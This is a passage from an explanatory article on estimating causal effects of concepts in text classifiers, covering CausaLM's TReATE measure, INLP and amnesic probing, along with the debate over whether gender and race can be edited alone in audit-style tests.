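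The minus sign means that BERT lowers the combined loss by making the treated concept harder to predict. The factor λ weights this term, and Feder and colleagues set it to 1 in every experiment.

The researchers used gradient reversal, a technique from 2016, because if they only subtracted the term, training could lower the combined loss by making the head itself worse. A bad head fails on any representation, so its failure would not show that BERT's representations had changed. During training, the computer works backwards through the network and calculates how a small increase in each learned number would change the loss. These results make up the gradient. A gradient-reversal layer between BERT and the head passes representations forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back.

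If a small increase in one of BERT's parameters would make adjectives easier to detect, ordinary training would increase that parameter, but the reversed gradient makes training decrease it. The head still receives the ordinary gradient, so it keeps getting better at detecting whatever information about adjectives remains, while BERT keeps changing to remove that information.

For adjectives, the researchers hid every adjective in a review and an equal number of other words, and the head had to predict whether each hidden word was an adjective. The start of the earlier hotel review might become:

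> My ___ found this ___ hotel, and it ___ ___.

The second and fourth gaps held adjectives ("little" and "lovely") and the other two did not. Because adjectives and non-adjectives are equal in number, random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The second head labeled all the other words by part of speech (noun, verb and so on), which was the control concept.

These tasks match the concept only loosely. The treated-concept head predicts whether a word is an adjective, but not what it means, so BERT could lose the information that "lovely" is an adjective and still encode that it is praise. The control task has a similar gap. A guest who liked a hotel will choose positive verbs as well as positive adjectives, so the guest's opinion is an obvious confounder. Labelling "enjoyed" as a verb does not ensure that BERT still encodes that it is positive.

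### From two classifiers to one number

Feder and colleagues named their measure the Textual Representation-based Average Treatment Effect, or TReATE. For each test text, they took the probabilities that the two classifiers gave to each class, subtracted one set from the other, dropped the signs and added up the results. They then averaged over all the texts:

TReATE = average over texts x of Σ |p_original(class | x) − p_altered(class | x)|

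The sum runs over the classes. In the researchers' example, the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) differ by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. For a sentiment classifier with two classes, a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 in the probability of "positive" counts as 0.4, because the probability of "negative" rises by the same amount. Elsewhere the article describes the measure as an average over classes, which would make the same fall count as 0.2. The choice affects how large a change in probability an effect of 0.4 represents, but not how the methods compare, since they all use the same convention.

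To check TReATE, the researchers needed cases in which they could also edit the text. They collected reviews of books, DVDs, electronics, kitchen appliances and films, and deleted every word that an automatic tagger had labelled as an adjective, so "It's a lovely table" became "It's a table". The deletions removed about an eighth of the words in a typical review. The researchers scored each review with the original classifier before and after the edit, and took the average change, computed with the same formula, as the true effect. They deleted adjectives rather than replacing them with their opposites because CausaLM removes a concept and cannot reverse it.

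They also made three versions of the data, to find out whether the method would register a classifier that had learned to depend on the concept:

- The balanced version kept all the reviews.
- The gentle version left out the negative reviews with the highest share of adjectives, so that many adjectives became a sign of a positive review.
- The aggressive version also left out the positive reviews with the lowest share, which made the correlation much stronger.

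For comparison, they computed CONEXP, short for conditional expectation. It is the plain difference between group averages, computed without any edits. Feder and colleagues report these results for adjectives:

| Version | True effect (deletion) | TReATE | CONEXP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.010 |
| Gentle | 0.376 | 0.351 | 0.094 |
| Aggressive | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 |

TReATE came within about 0.03 of the true effect each time. The weak correlation in the gentle version did not make the classifier more dependent on adjectives, but the strong correlation increased their effect by 60%, and TReATE's estimate also rose.

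The "true" effect also includes an off-target change, because deleting adjectives leaves fragments such as "The beds were". Feder and colleagues hoped that deletion would not harm the grammar but accepted that it sometimes would. They also point out that deletion measures the literal impact of adjectives, which express only part of the more abstract concept they had in mind.

The two columns also describe different changes. The original classifier scores reviews with their adjectives deleted, a kind of text that was not in its training data. The classifier on the altered BERT scores ordinary reviews, and training has let it compensate for the missing information by relying more on verbs and nouns. The method doesn't guarantee that these two changes will be the same size, so their close match is an empirical finding about this data and may not hold for other concepts.

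### Why group averages came out near zero

In the balanced version, CONEXP estimated the effect of adjectives at 0.010, when the true effect was 0.397. Much of this gap is unrelated to confounding, although Feder and colleagues present it as evidence for a causal approach.

Deleting adjectives from a positive review takes away praise, so the probability of "positive" falls. Deleting them from a negative review takes away criticism, so the probability rises. The true effect and TReATE drop the signs for each review before averaging, and both changes count. CONEXP averages first and drops the signs afterwards, by which time opposite changes have cancelled. Two invented reviews show the result:

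| | Probability of "positive" | After deletion | Change | Change without signs, both classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Negative review | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |

Here the averages with and without adjectives are both 0.5, so their difference is 0, but the average change per review is 0.4. These figures are close to those in the balanced row of the results, and the example contains no confounder.

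The formulas in CausaLM are inconsistent about when to drop the signs. The formal definition of TReATE averages first and drops the signs afterwards, as CONEXP does, but the formula the researchers used in the experiments drops the sign for each text before averaging. A fair test of confounding would compare CONEXP with the average effect of real edits, with signs kept. Any remaining difference would then come from differences between the two groups of texts. The published tables contain only the version without signs.

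Which average to use depends on the purpose. The signed average shows whether adjectives make the classifier more favourable overall, while the unsigned average shows how much its output depends on adjectives in either direction. A classifier that treats adjectives correctly can still have an unsigned average of 0.4.

### Swapping gender and race

The second set of tests used sentences that a program can edit cleanly. Feder and colleagues started from Kiritchenko and Mohammad's template corpus, but its sentences were so short and similar that a classifier trained on them could have just memorised which label goes with each emotion word.

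The researchers therefore built the Enriched Equity Evaluation Corpus (EEEC), which has 33,738 sentences from 42 templates, with a median length of 14 words instead of 6. They added places, times, family members, emotion words that fit more than one mood, and filler sentences. For each mood, three of the 13 fillers were five times as likely to appear as the others, which gave the classifier something to learn besides names and emotion words.

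The classifier labeled the mood of each sentence. For each sentence, such as "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", the researchers made one version with the gender changed ("Dan feels excited as he walks to the gym") and one with the race changed, by replacing Sara with Nia. When gender was the treated concept, race was the control, and vice versa.

In the balanced version, names did not depend on mood. In the gentle version for gender, 90% of the joyful sentences had female names, while the angry, sad and fearful ones were split evenly between female and male names. In the aggressive version, 90% of the joyful sentences and only 10% of the rest had female names. The versions for race followed the same pattern.

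Feder and colleagues also tested iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method introduced in *Null It Out* (2020). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept from the representation. The classifier's weights W define a direction, which INLP removes by multiplying every representation by a projection matrix P for which WP = 0. Other directions often still contain information about the concept, so INLP trains a new classifier on the projected representations and repeats the procedure until no linear classifier predicts the concept better than guessing.

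| Concept and version | True effect (swap) | TReATE | CONEXP | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.313 |
| Gender, gentle | 0.113 | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.331 |
| Gender, aggressive | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race, balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.591 |
| Race, gentle | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.621 |
| Race, aggressive | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.190 | 0.650 |

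TReATE was never more than 0.039 from the true effect, and it clearly separated the strongly biased classifiers from the others.

The balanced gender row shows the effect of cancellation without any confounding. The names were random with respect to mood, so nothing could influence both gender and mood. CONEXP was still only 0.020, against a true effect of 0.086. Apart from sampling noise, the whole difference must come from CONEXP averaging before it drops the signs.

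The CONEXP value for race in the balanced version is probably a misprint. The table gives 0.08 against a true effect of 0.014, but without confounding, an average of signed values cannot exceed the average of their absolute values, apart from sampling noise. The confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.014, so its lower end is above its upper end. A value of 0.008 with an interval from 0.002 to 0.014 would resolve both problems. CONEXP would then have underestimated this effect too, although Feder and colleagues describe the value as an overestimate.

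The CONEXP of 0.057 reported in the aggressive gender row is also odd. Suppose there are 100 sentences, 20 for each of five moods. Then 18 of the 26 sentences about women are joyful (69%), but only 2 of the 74 about men (3%). An accurate classifier tested on such sentences would give joy an average probability about 0.66 higher for women, so CONEXP would be far above 0.057. The reported value would make sense if the test sentences had randomly assigned names, but then they would contain no confounding that could bias CONEXP.

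These experiments are therefore weak evidence about how badly confounding distorts group averages. Goyal and colleagues' experiment with coloured bars is better evidence, because the true effect of colour was zero but the group averages were far apart.

INLP greatly overestimates the effects, especially for race in the balanced version, where it gave 0.591 for an effect of 0.014. Feder and colleagues suggest that INLP may erase control concepts along with the treated one, because nothing protects them. Later work points to a second cause. According to *Shielded Representations* (2023), every projection shrinks the representation, so enough of them would reduce it to zero. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 INLP projections with a single well-aimed one. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and disturbed the rest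 of the representation less.

The comparison was also uneven because Feder and colleagues gave INLP only one summary vector for each text and used logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, while their own classifiers used the representations of all the words. The numbers in the INLP column may therefore partly reflect the difference between the two kinds of classifier.

### Do separately trained classifiers inflate small effects?

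TReATE exceeded the true effect in five of the six rows for gender and race, and for race in the balanced version it was more than three times the true effect. This is probably because TReATE compares two separately trained classifiers, which rarely agree exactly even when neither has lost any information. If one gives a sentence a 0.90 probability of joy and the other gives it 0.87, the difference adds to TReATE. The formula ignores whether each difference is positive or negative, so the differences accumulate instead of averaging out.

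Variation between training runs would matter little for an effect of 0.6 but a great deal for one of 0.014. The confidence intervals do not include it, because Feder and colleagues computed them from the variation between test texts. The published settings list a single random seed.

The researchers did define a suitable control, a third BERT trained on the same texts with its ordinary tasks and no forgetting. Comparing a classifier built on this model with one built on the original BERT would show how large TReATE is when the training removes no concept, but the results tables omit this comparison. The researchers do report that using the third model instead of the original BERT as the starting point gave very similar results. Extra training on reviews therefore explains little of the measured effects, but the two classifiers being compared were still trained separately.

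The experiments on topics give some idea of the size of the problem. Feder and colleagues used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to sort the reviews' vocabulary into 50 topics. For each kind of product, they picked its most typical topic. The film topic's leading words include "movie", "film" and "acting". They then trained BERT to forget the chosen topic while keeping the next most typical one.

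Topics have no true effect to compare with, since nobody can delete a topic from a review and leave a readable text. The researchers checked instead whether forgetting the film topic changed the scores of film reviews most:

| Reviews of | Average share of the film topic | TReATE, balanced version |
|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.281 | 0.207 |
| DVDs | 0.225 | 0.185 |
| Books | 0.014 | 0.185 |
| Kitchen appliances | 0.002 | 0.147 |
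| Electronics | 0.003 | 0.140 |

The film topic had its largest estimated effect on film reviews, which Feder and colleagues take as a sign that the method works. But kitchen reviews hardly mention films, and making BERT forget the topic still appeared to change their scores by 0.147, about 70% of the figure for film reviews. The true effect on kitchen reviews need not be exactly zero, since a classifier may use the absence of film vocabulary as a clue. But much of the 0.147 probably comes from differences between the two classifiers or from other information that the altered BERT lost. The estimated effect on unrelated reviews was smaller for the book topic, at 0.034 on electronics reviews compared with 0.131 on book reviews.

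When the researchers protected a second control topic, the estimate for film reviews fell from 0.207 to 0.190. They conclude that some of the original figure reflected confounding. But in the aggressive version, the estimate rose from 0.605 to 0.607. Changes of this size could be noise from retraining.

### Did BERT lose the right information?

Without a set of edited texts, a researcher has to judge CausaLM by the information the altered BERT has lost and kept. Feder and colleagues trained new classifiers to predict the treated concept from each version of BERT. With the original representations, some were almost 100% accurate. With the altered ones, accuracy fell to slightly above chance for gender and adjectives, and it fell somewhat less for race and topics. Classifiers for the control concepts lost only 2 to 10 percentage points.

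These checks are probes, so they have the weaknesses described earlier. When one classifier fails to recover the concept, another might still succeed. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) and *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (Lemberger and Saillenfest, 2024) both cite a 2018 study by Elazar and Goldberg and warn that gradient reversal does not remove all the information.

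Feder and colleagues report that the BERT trained to forget adjectives had a slightly lower loss when predicting hidden words than a BERT trained without forgetting. They take this to mean that the training did no general damage. It could also mean that BERT kept more information about adjectives than the probes detected. Forgetting adjectives should make BERT worse at this task, because the gap in "it was ___" is easier to fill for a model that can tell that an adjective is likely there.

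As a stronger check, the researchers trained classifiers on the aggressive data, where the treated concept was a misleading clue to the label, and tested them on balanced data, where the clue was useless. A classifier that could not detect the concept should do better on the balanced data than one that could.

| Treated concept | Original BERT | Extra training, no forgetting | Altered BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
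| Adjectives | 75.0% | 74.4% | 79.3% |
| Topics | 58.4% | 56.4% | 74.2% |
| Gender | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.1% |
| Race | 92.2% | 91.9% | 97.0% |

Accuracy rose for all four concepts. Extra training without forgetting lowered accuracy slightly, so the improvement must come from the added heads. The altered BERT had therefore lost information that the classifiers would otherwise have used, whether or not TReATE measures the size of the effect correctly. The improvement was smallest for adjectives, with about 17% of errors removed, compared with 38% for topics and about 62% for gender and race. This is consistent with a forgetting task that doesn't depend on what adjectives mean.

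### Removing a concept is different from switching it

CausaLM treats a concept as either present or absent. This suits adjectives, which a text can do without, but a sentence with "he" or "she" always conveys a gender. The real edits in the EEEC switched the gender, while the altered BERT was meant to have no information about gender. Feder and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch as a limitation but note that the estimates were still accurate.

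TReATE's accuracy is puzzling. Suppose a classifier gives a sentence about a woman a 0.6 probability of joy and the same sentence about a man 0.4, while a classifier without information about gender gives both 0.5. Switching the gender changes the probability by 0.2, but removing it changes the probability by only 0.1. By this reasoning, TReATE should have been about half the true effect, or about 0.105 for gender in the aggressive version, but it was 0.241. Differences between separately trained classifiers may have raised the estimate, in which case two errors in opposite directions produced the close match.

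Lemberger and Saillenfest developed a method that does switch a concept's value. They split each text's representation into a small part from which a linear classifier can predict the concept and a much larger part from which it cannot. To change the person in a text from a man to a woman, they keep the larger part and replace the small part with the value that usually accompanies that larger part in texts about women. The same text classifier scores the original and edited representations, so differences between training runs cannot affect the estimate.

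They tested the method on an extended version of the EEEC with 40,000 sentences and three racial groups. Their measure also drops the signs, but it halves the sum over classes.

| Concept and version | Real edits | Switched representations |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, balanced | 0.159 | 0.013 |
| Gender, aggressive | 0.225 | 0.280 |
| Race, balanced | 0.161 | 0.020 |
| Race, aggressive | 0.192 | 0.211 |

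The estimates were fairly close for the biased classifiers. For the balanced ones, real edits changed the output by about 0.16, even though gender and race had no correlation with mood. This is probably because each edit also introduces a new name, which moves the output slightly up or down. These changes would cancel out in a signed average but not in an unsigned one. An unsigned effect of 0.16 is therefore poor evidence of bias, because it may only reflect the classifier's instability when names change.

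The same doubt applies to the effect of 0.086 that Feder and colleagues found for gender in their balanced version and attribute to gender information in BERT. Names alone probably do not explain this effect, because the race edits also replaced the name and changed the output by only 0.014. The gender edits changed pronouns as well as names.

### Confounders that nobody named

CausaLM protects only the confounders that a researcher has listed. The researcher has to draw a causal graph of the concepts behind the text, choose the control concepts from it and have labels for each. Feder and colleagues say that different controls will probably give different estimates. They argue that every explanation of a model rests on assumptions about how its texts came about, and that a graph at least lets others criticize these assumptions.

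The researchers knew the possible confounders in the EEEC because they had built its sentences themselves. They accept that the adjective and topic experiments, which use real reviews, may contain confounders they did not identify. If forgetting adjectives also damages BERT's information about, say, the length or formality of a review, TReATE includes that damage in the effect of adjectives. The graph must also show whether some concepts cause others, since forgetting a concept may remove its consequences. The best test is a comparison with edits made by people. When the CEBaB project later ran that test, a simple matching baseline did better than CausaLM.

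### Amnesic probing

At about the same time, Elazar and colleagues removed information from BERT's representations without retraining the model. Their method, amnesic probing, uses INLP to remove a grammatical property, passes the result to BERT's word-prediction layer and records how many words BERT still predicts correctly. They rejected gradient reversal partly because it changes the model, and they wanted to study the original.

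Because INLP damages representations, they added a control that removes the same number of directions at random. A property counts as important only if removing it does more harm than the random removal. Before any change, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, a high figure because the words were visible in the input.

| Property removed | Directions removed (of 768) | Probe accuracy | Words correct after removal | After random removal |
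|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Broad part of speech is the clearest case of a property that BERT uses. Removing it lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than 5. The figure for grammatical relations is much harder to interpret, because INLP left only 30 of 768 directions and random removal lowered accuracy almost as much. Probes could predict the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much BERT's accuracy fell when the property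 was removed.

Elazar and colleagues also checked whether INLP had removed too much. They gave BERT the correct labels for the removed property and retrained the word-prediction layer. Accuracy recovered to 97% for broad part of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so INLP must have removed other useful information along with the relations.

Amnesic probing avoids one weakness of CausaLM because the same model makes the predictions before and after the change. However, it cannot protect a control concept, and INLP removes only information that a linear classifier can find. The random control used in amnesic probing would be a useful addition to CausaLM. A researcher could train BERT to forget a label assigned to texts at random, then compute TReATE as usual to see how large an effect the method produces for a concept that does not exist.

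## When does an edit measure the effect of a concept?

In the first example, changing "lovely" to "horrible" in a hotel review lowered a classifier's score by 0.86. Someone might use this result to support any of three claims, listed here from weakest to strongest:

1. Changing this word lowered the score of this review by 0.86.
2. Praise raises the classifier's scores.
3. The classifier decides by whether the guest liked the hotel.

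A deterministic model always gives the same output for the same text, so two runs establish the claim about the word exactly. The claim holds even if the edit is clumsy or the new sentence makes no sense.

The claim about praise covers many reviews and many ways of praising a hotel, but it holds only for texts like the ones tested. It requires edits that change praise and nothing else that affects the score. The claim about how the classifier computes the score needs more evidence, because praise could raise every score a little while the price of the room determined most of it. A researcher would also have to show that changing the price without changing the praise hardly affects the score.

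### One concept, many possible edits

An editor can turn praise into criticism only by changing words, and many different changes would do it. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the general problem with the example of a bird that has learned to peck at red objects. Changing an object from red to blue could mean changing it from crimson to cyan or from scarlet to turquoise. It makes sense to speak of the effect of red only if all such changes have the same effect on the pecking, a condition called causal consistency. If the bird pecked at crimson objects but ignored scarlet ones, crimson would have an effect, but there would be no single effect of red.

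Exact agreement is too much to ask of a text classifier. Mossé and colleagues suggest a looser standard, under which the average effect must be close to almost all of the individual effects. Here are two invented classifiers and three replacements for "lovely":

| Replacement | Change in score, classifier A | Change in score, classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| "horrible" | −0.86 | −0.86 |
| "dreadful" | −0.84 | −0.30 |
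| "unpleasant" | −0.82 | −0.02 |
| Average | −0.84 | −0.39 |

The average describes every replacement well for classifier A but none of them for classifier B, so the finding for B is about the word "horrible", not criticism in general. A researcher who tried only "horrible" could not tell the two classifiers apart.

### Removing a concept and reversing it

Removal and reversal are different treatments, and their effects can be far apart. Suppose a classifier gives these scores:

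| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| "The room was clean and quiet." | 0.90 |
| "The room was quiet." | 0.88 |
| "The room was dirty and quiet." | 0.30 |

Removing cleanliness changes the score by −0.02, and reversing it changes the score by −0.60. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the first might conclude that the classifier ignores cleanliness.

Conversely, a classifier might lower its score whenever a review mentions a refund, whether the hotel paid it or refused. Changing "paid" to "refused" would then have no effect, but deleting the sentence would raise the score.

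Some concepts, such as gender, cannot simply be removed from a text. Replacing "he" with "they" introduces a third value, and a classifier may treat "they" as plural.

Two instructions to a language model can also name the same concept but specify different treatments. Reber and colleagues point out that asking for a "more helpful" answer differs from asking for a more helpful answer with additional relevant information. A report of an effect should therefore state both the name of the concept and the instruction or rule that produced the edits.

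### Concepts that cause other concepts

Sometimes one concept causes another. In CausaLM, Feder and colleagues discuss a classifier that reads a doctor's note and decides whether a patient should stay in hospital. The patient's depression influences the treatment the doctor recommends, and the recommendation influences the note. An editor who removes the depression from the note therefore has to decide whether to keep the recommendation.

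Suppose the note mentions both, and the classifier gives these probabilities:

| Version of the note | Probability of "stay" |
|---|---|
| Depressed, doctor recommends close observation | 0.80 |
| Not depressed, doctor recommends close observation | 0.70 |
| Not depressed, doctor recommends weekly appointments | 0.30 |

Removing the depression while holding the recommendation fixed changes the probability by −0.10, which is the direct effect. If the recommendation also changes as it would have in reality, the effect is −0.50. A hospital that wants to know how the classifier will treat patients without depression needs the −0.50 figure. The direct effect is more useful to a developer who suspects that the classifier reacts to the diagnosis itself.

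Feder and colleagues acknowledge that their method would combine the direct effect with the effect through the recommendation. They also describe a case in which nobody could estimate the effect of either depression or the recommendation. If depression alone determines the recommendation, and the doctor writes the note from the recommendation alone, then no two notes can differ in one and agree in the other, and a note without a recommendation would have to be blank.

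### Texts that nobody would write

The middle version of the note is odd because the doctor orders close observation for no stated reason. Such combinations may be so rare that ordinary texts contain no examples. Avoiding this problem requires a statistical condition called overlap, which means that both values of the treatment have some chance of occurring with every combination of the other relevant features.

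Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, explain the condition with emails. They ask how much sooner people answer a polite email than a rude one, using existing emails without editing them. Topic and writing level may be confounders, and there may be others that nobody has listed. Matching polite and rude emails on their full text would control for every confounder in the text, but no such matches exist because the text also determines the tone. Given the full text, the probability that an email is polite is either 0 or 1.

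To solve this, Gui and Veitch divide the text into a part that depends on tone alone, a part that depends on topic and similar features alone, and a part that depends on both. They then compare emails that match on the last two parts. The result is a controlled direct effect, which leaves out any influence that tone has in combination with topic. For example, a polite request for a favour may include an offer of something in return, and this offer would be held fixed.

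The method still requires overlap in the parts that remain. It also assumes that readers perceive the tone the writer intended. Editors make a similar assumption when they expect a classifier to detect the change they meant to make.

An editor can write a rude version of a polite text and obtain a score that ordinary data could not provide, but the rude version may still be unlikely to occur in practice. A classifier will score a rude letter of condolence, for example, although its training data probably included nothing similar. If many edited texts are this unlikely, their average effect describes the classifier's behaviour on texts it will hardly ever receive. Leaving them out avoids this problem but limits the conclusion to the kinds of text that remain.

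Broken grammar raises the same difficulty. A useful check is to make an equally disruptive edit that leaves the concept unchanged. Suppose that deleting five adjectives from each review changes the scores by 0.30 on average, and deleting five other words changes them by 0.25. Most of the effect of deleting adjectives may then come from the damage to the sentences.

### Words that back each other up

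Even a perfect edit can miss a feature that the classifier uses. Imagine one classifier that outputs 1 (positive) if a review contains "lovely" or "recommend", and another that requires both words:

| Words present | Either word is enough | Both words needed |
|---|---|---|
| "lovely" and "recommend" | 1 | 1 |
| "recommend" only | 1 | 0 |
| "lovely" only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

When a review contains both "lovely" and "recommend" and either word is enough to produce the classifier's output, removing just one of them has no effect, but removing both changes the output by −1. Because the words are redundant, a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though nothing else affects the output.

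If the classifier needs both words, removing either one changes the output by −1. These effects add up to −2, but removing both words still changes the output by only −1. The words interact in both classifiers, so the single effects add up to too much for this one and too little for the other.

Redundancy is common in ordinary writing. In the earlier hotel review, the guest's second booking still conveyed approval after a script deleted every adjective. A researcher can look for redundancy by changing features separately and together, but the number of versions doubles with each feature, so ten features would require 1,024 versions of every text.

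### Necessary and sufficient features

Deleting a word tests whether the output needs it. Adding the word to other texts tests whether it can produce the output. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, define two probabilities that separate these questions:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature, in texts that have both the feature and the label.
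- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the label would appear if someone added the feature, in texts that have neither.

They define both probabilities for the correct label of a text, but a researcher can use a classifier's output instead. Suppose that 70% of the reviews with "lovely" also contain "recommend". For the classifier that needs only one of the words, deleting "lovely" changes the output in the remaining 30%, so the probability of necessity is 0.3. Adding "lovely" to a negative review always changes the output to positive, so the probability of sufficiency is 1.

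For the classifier that needs both words, the probability of necessity is 1. Adding "lovely" changes its prediction only in reviews that already contain "recommend". If 10% of the reviews without "lovely" contain "recommend", the probability of sufficiency is 0.1. "Lovely" would therefore look more important to this classifier than to the first if we measured its effect by deleting the word, and less important if we measured it by adding the word.

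The distinction also affects whether a large effect is a fault. In film reviews, "Spielberg" should be neither necessary nor sufficient for a positive label, because replacing the director's name does not change the opinion. By contrast, in one of Joshi and colleagues' examples, the first sentence is about a differential that compounds to a hefty sum over time, and the second is "The differential will not grow". A reader needs the word "not" to know that the second sentence contradicts the first, so even an ideal model should change its answer when an editor removes the word.

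These probabilities depend on the rest of the text. The title *Titanic* usually has no bearing on whether a review is positive, but it matters a great deal when the review says another film was on a similar level.

A classifier may still misuse "not" by predicting a contradiction whenever the word appears. Removing the word cannot reveal this, because the output of a correct classifier should change too. The researcher has to keep "not" and vary the rest of the text, which adds new features that may cause other errors.

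Joshi and colleagues demonstrate the problem with word overlap, another feature that models tend to rely on too much. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same design, to predict whether one sentence follows from another. A model that relies on overlap will predict "yes" whenever the two sentences share most of their words. The researchers tested for this with two sets of high-overlap sentence pairs for which the correct answer was "no". One set came from HANS, a collection built for this purpose, and the other from the same source as the training data.

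| Model | Correct on HANS | Correct on ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa | 56.2% | 93.6% |

Both models would appear to rely heavily on overlap when tested on the HANS pairs, but much less when tested on the ordinary pairs. HANS also tests grammar that was rare in the training data, such as the passive voice and adverbs like "probably", so the models' low scores on it may partly reflect unfamiliar grammar.

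### Effects that cancel out

How far opposite effects cancel in an average depends on the sample. Suppose that adding the word "small" raises the score of a phone review by 0.4 and lowers the score of a review about restaurant portions by 0.4. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the average effect is zero:

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0

The average effect is +0.24 if 80% of the reviews are about phones and −0.24 if 80% are about restaurants. The classifier is the same in all three cases and only the sample changes, so an average effect depends on both the classifier and the collection of texts.

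Ignoring the signs would give 0.4 for every sample but hide the direction of the effects. A plot or table of the individual effects would show two clear groups, and the researcher could then report the effects for phones and restaurants separately.

### Can gender or race change alone?

The most contested edits are those that change a person's gender or race. They resemble a well-known 2004 experiment, which Mossé and colleagues describe. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers CVs with randomly assigned Black- or white-sounding names. The CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more calls for interviews. Swapping the names in a text is the same kind of experiment, called an audit study, but it tests a classifier instead of employers.

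In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) objects to describing the result as the effect of race. She views racial categories as social constructions, and holds that practices such as slavery, colonisation and segregation gave certain physical features their significance. On this view, calling two candidates identical except for race reduces race to its signs, such as skin colour or a name. But these signs also affect how people interpret everything else about a candidate, so the candidates are not otherwise identical.

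Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the argument to causal graphs. Such graphs assume modularity, meaning that one causal connection can be changed without altering the others. In their example, a graph shows being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass. A researcher could then imagine all Catholics going to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, and according to the graph, Catholicism would otherwise be unchanged. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that practices such as Mass are part of what makes Catholicism what it is, so the relation is constitutive, like that between a water molecule and its atoms, rather than causal.

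Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about sex and graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, mostly because women applied more often to competitive departments. Within departments, the gap vanished. A standard causal analysis treats the choice of department as a separate effect of sex and holds it fixed. They argue that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in society, so a researcher who sets it aside is no longer studying the same category.

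*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) similarly concludes that counterfactual tests of fairness may require an incoherent theory of what race is.

*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) discusses a legal dispute about a man whose employer fires him for being married to a man. Whether the employer would have treated a woman the same way may depend on whether she is married to a man or a woman. The same problem arises when editing Tom's gender in the sentence "Tom and his husband moved in." Changing it to "Anna and her husband moved in" keeps the husband but makes the couple different-sex, and changing it to "Anna and her wife moved in" keeps the couple same-sex but changes the spouse's gender, so neither edit changes only Tom's gender.

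#### Editing a signal instead of the category

Defenders of audit studies reply that a researcher can change the race a decision-maker perceives without changing anyone's race. Kohler-Hausmann describes a proposal by the statisticians Greiner and Rubin that defines the treatment as this perceived race. The researcher can then vary it while keeping the candidate's qualifications the same.

Weinberger prefers to speak of signals. In an audit study, the candidate's name is a signal that reliably indicates race, and the researcher replaces it with a name the candidate would plausibly have had if they were of another race. He compares this to testing whether authenticity raises the price of a painting. A dealer can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer, even though nobody can turn a forgery into an original.

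The reply makes name swaps easier to justify, but only as tests of a signal of race, not of race as a whole. The result does not include the effects of race on a person's schooling or career, because the rest of the CV stays the same. The name must also indicate race and not something else. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names using birth records and a survey. They left out names such as Maurice and Jerome because respondents did not associate them with Black people, even though the birth records showed that link. Weinberger accepts that what counts as a signal for race depends partly on social and moral questions.

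Studies have found that names associated with Black Americans also trigger beliefs about social class and criminal records. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* that researchers must decide whether these beliefs are part of perceiving race or are confounders. More data cannot settle this question. Suppose that swapping white-sounding names for Black-sounding ones changes a classifier's score by −0.05, but by only −0.01 when the names suggest the same social class. The effect of race is −0.05 if class associations are part of what people perceive as race, and −0.01 if they are a confounder.

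Keeping the rest of a file identical does not solve the problem either. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann consider two people, one Black and one white, arrested in the same poor and largely Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn. A prosecutor may find the location unremarkable for the Black person and surprising for the white person, so the same words in their files would have different meanings. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that audit studies can be evidence of discrimination, but that this evidence depends on a judgement about which similarities entitle people to equal treatment, and that researchers should state this judgement openly.

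Mossé and colleagues try to keep the causal language while accepting that race is a social construction. They treat race as a summary of many narrower features, as red is a summary of crimson and scarlet. An object's colour can't change without its shade changing, but colour can still be a cause. Likewise, a change in race always involves a change in some of the features that make it up. The researcher has to list these features so that critics can dispute them. The effect of a name swap counts as an effect of race only if other changes to the listed features would have much the same effect.

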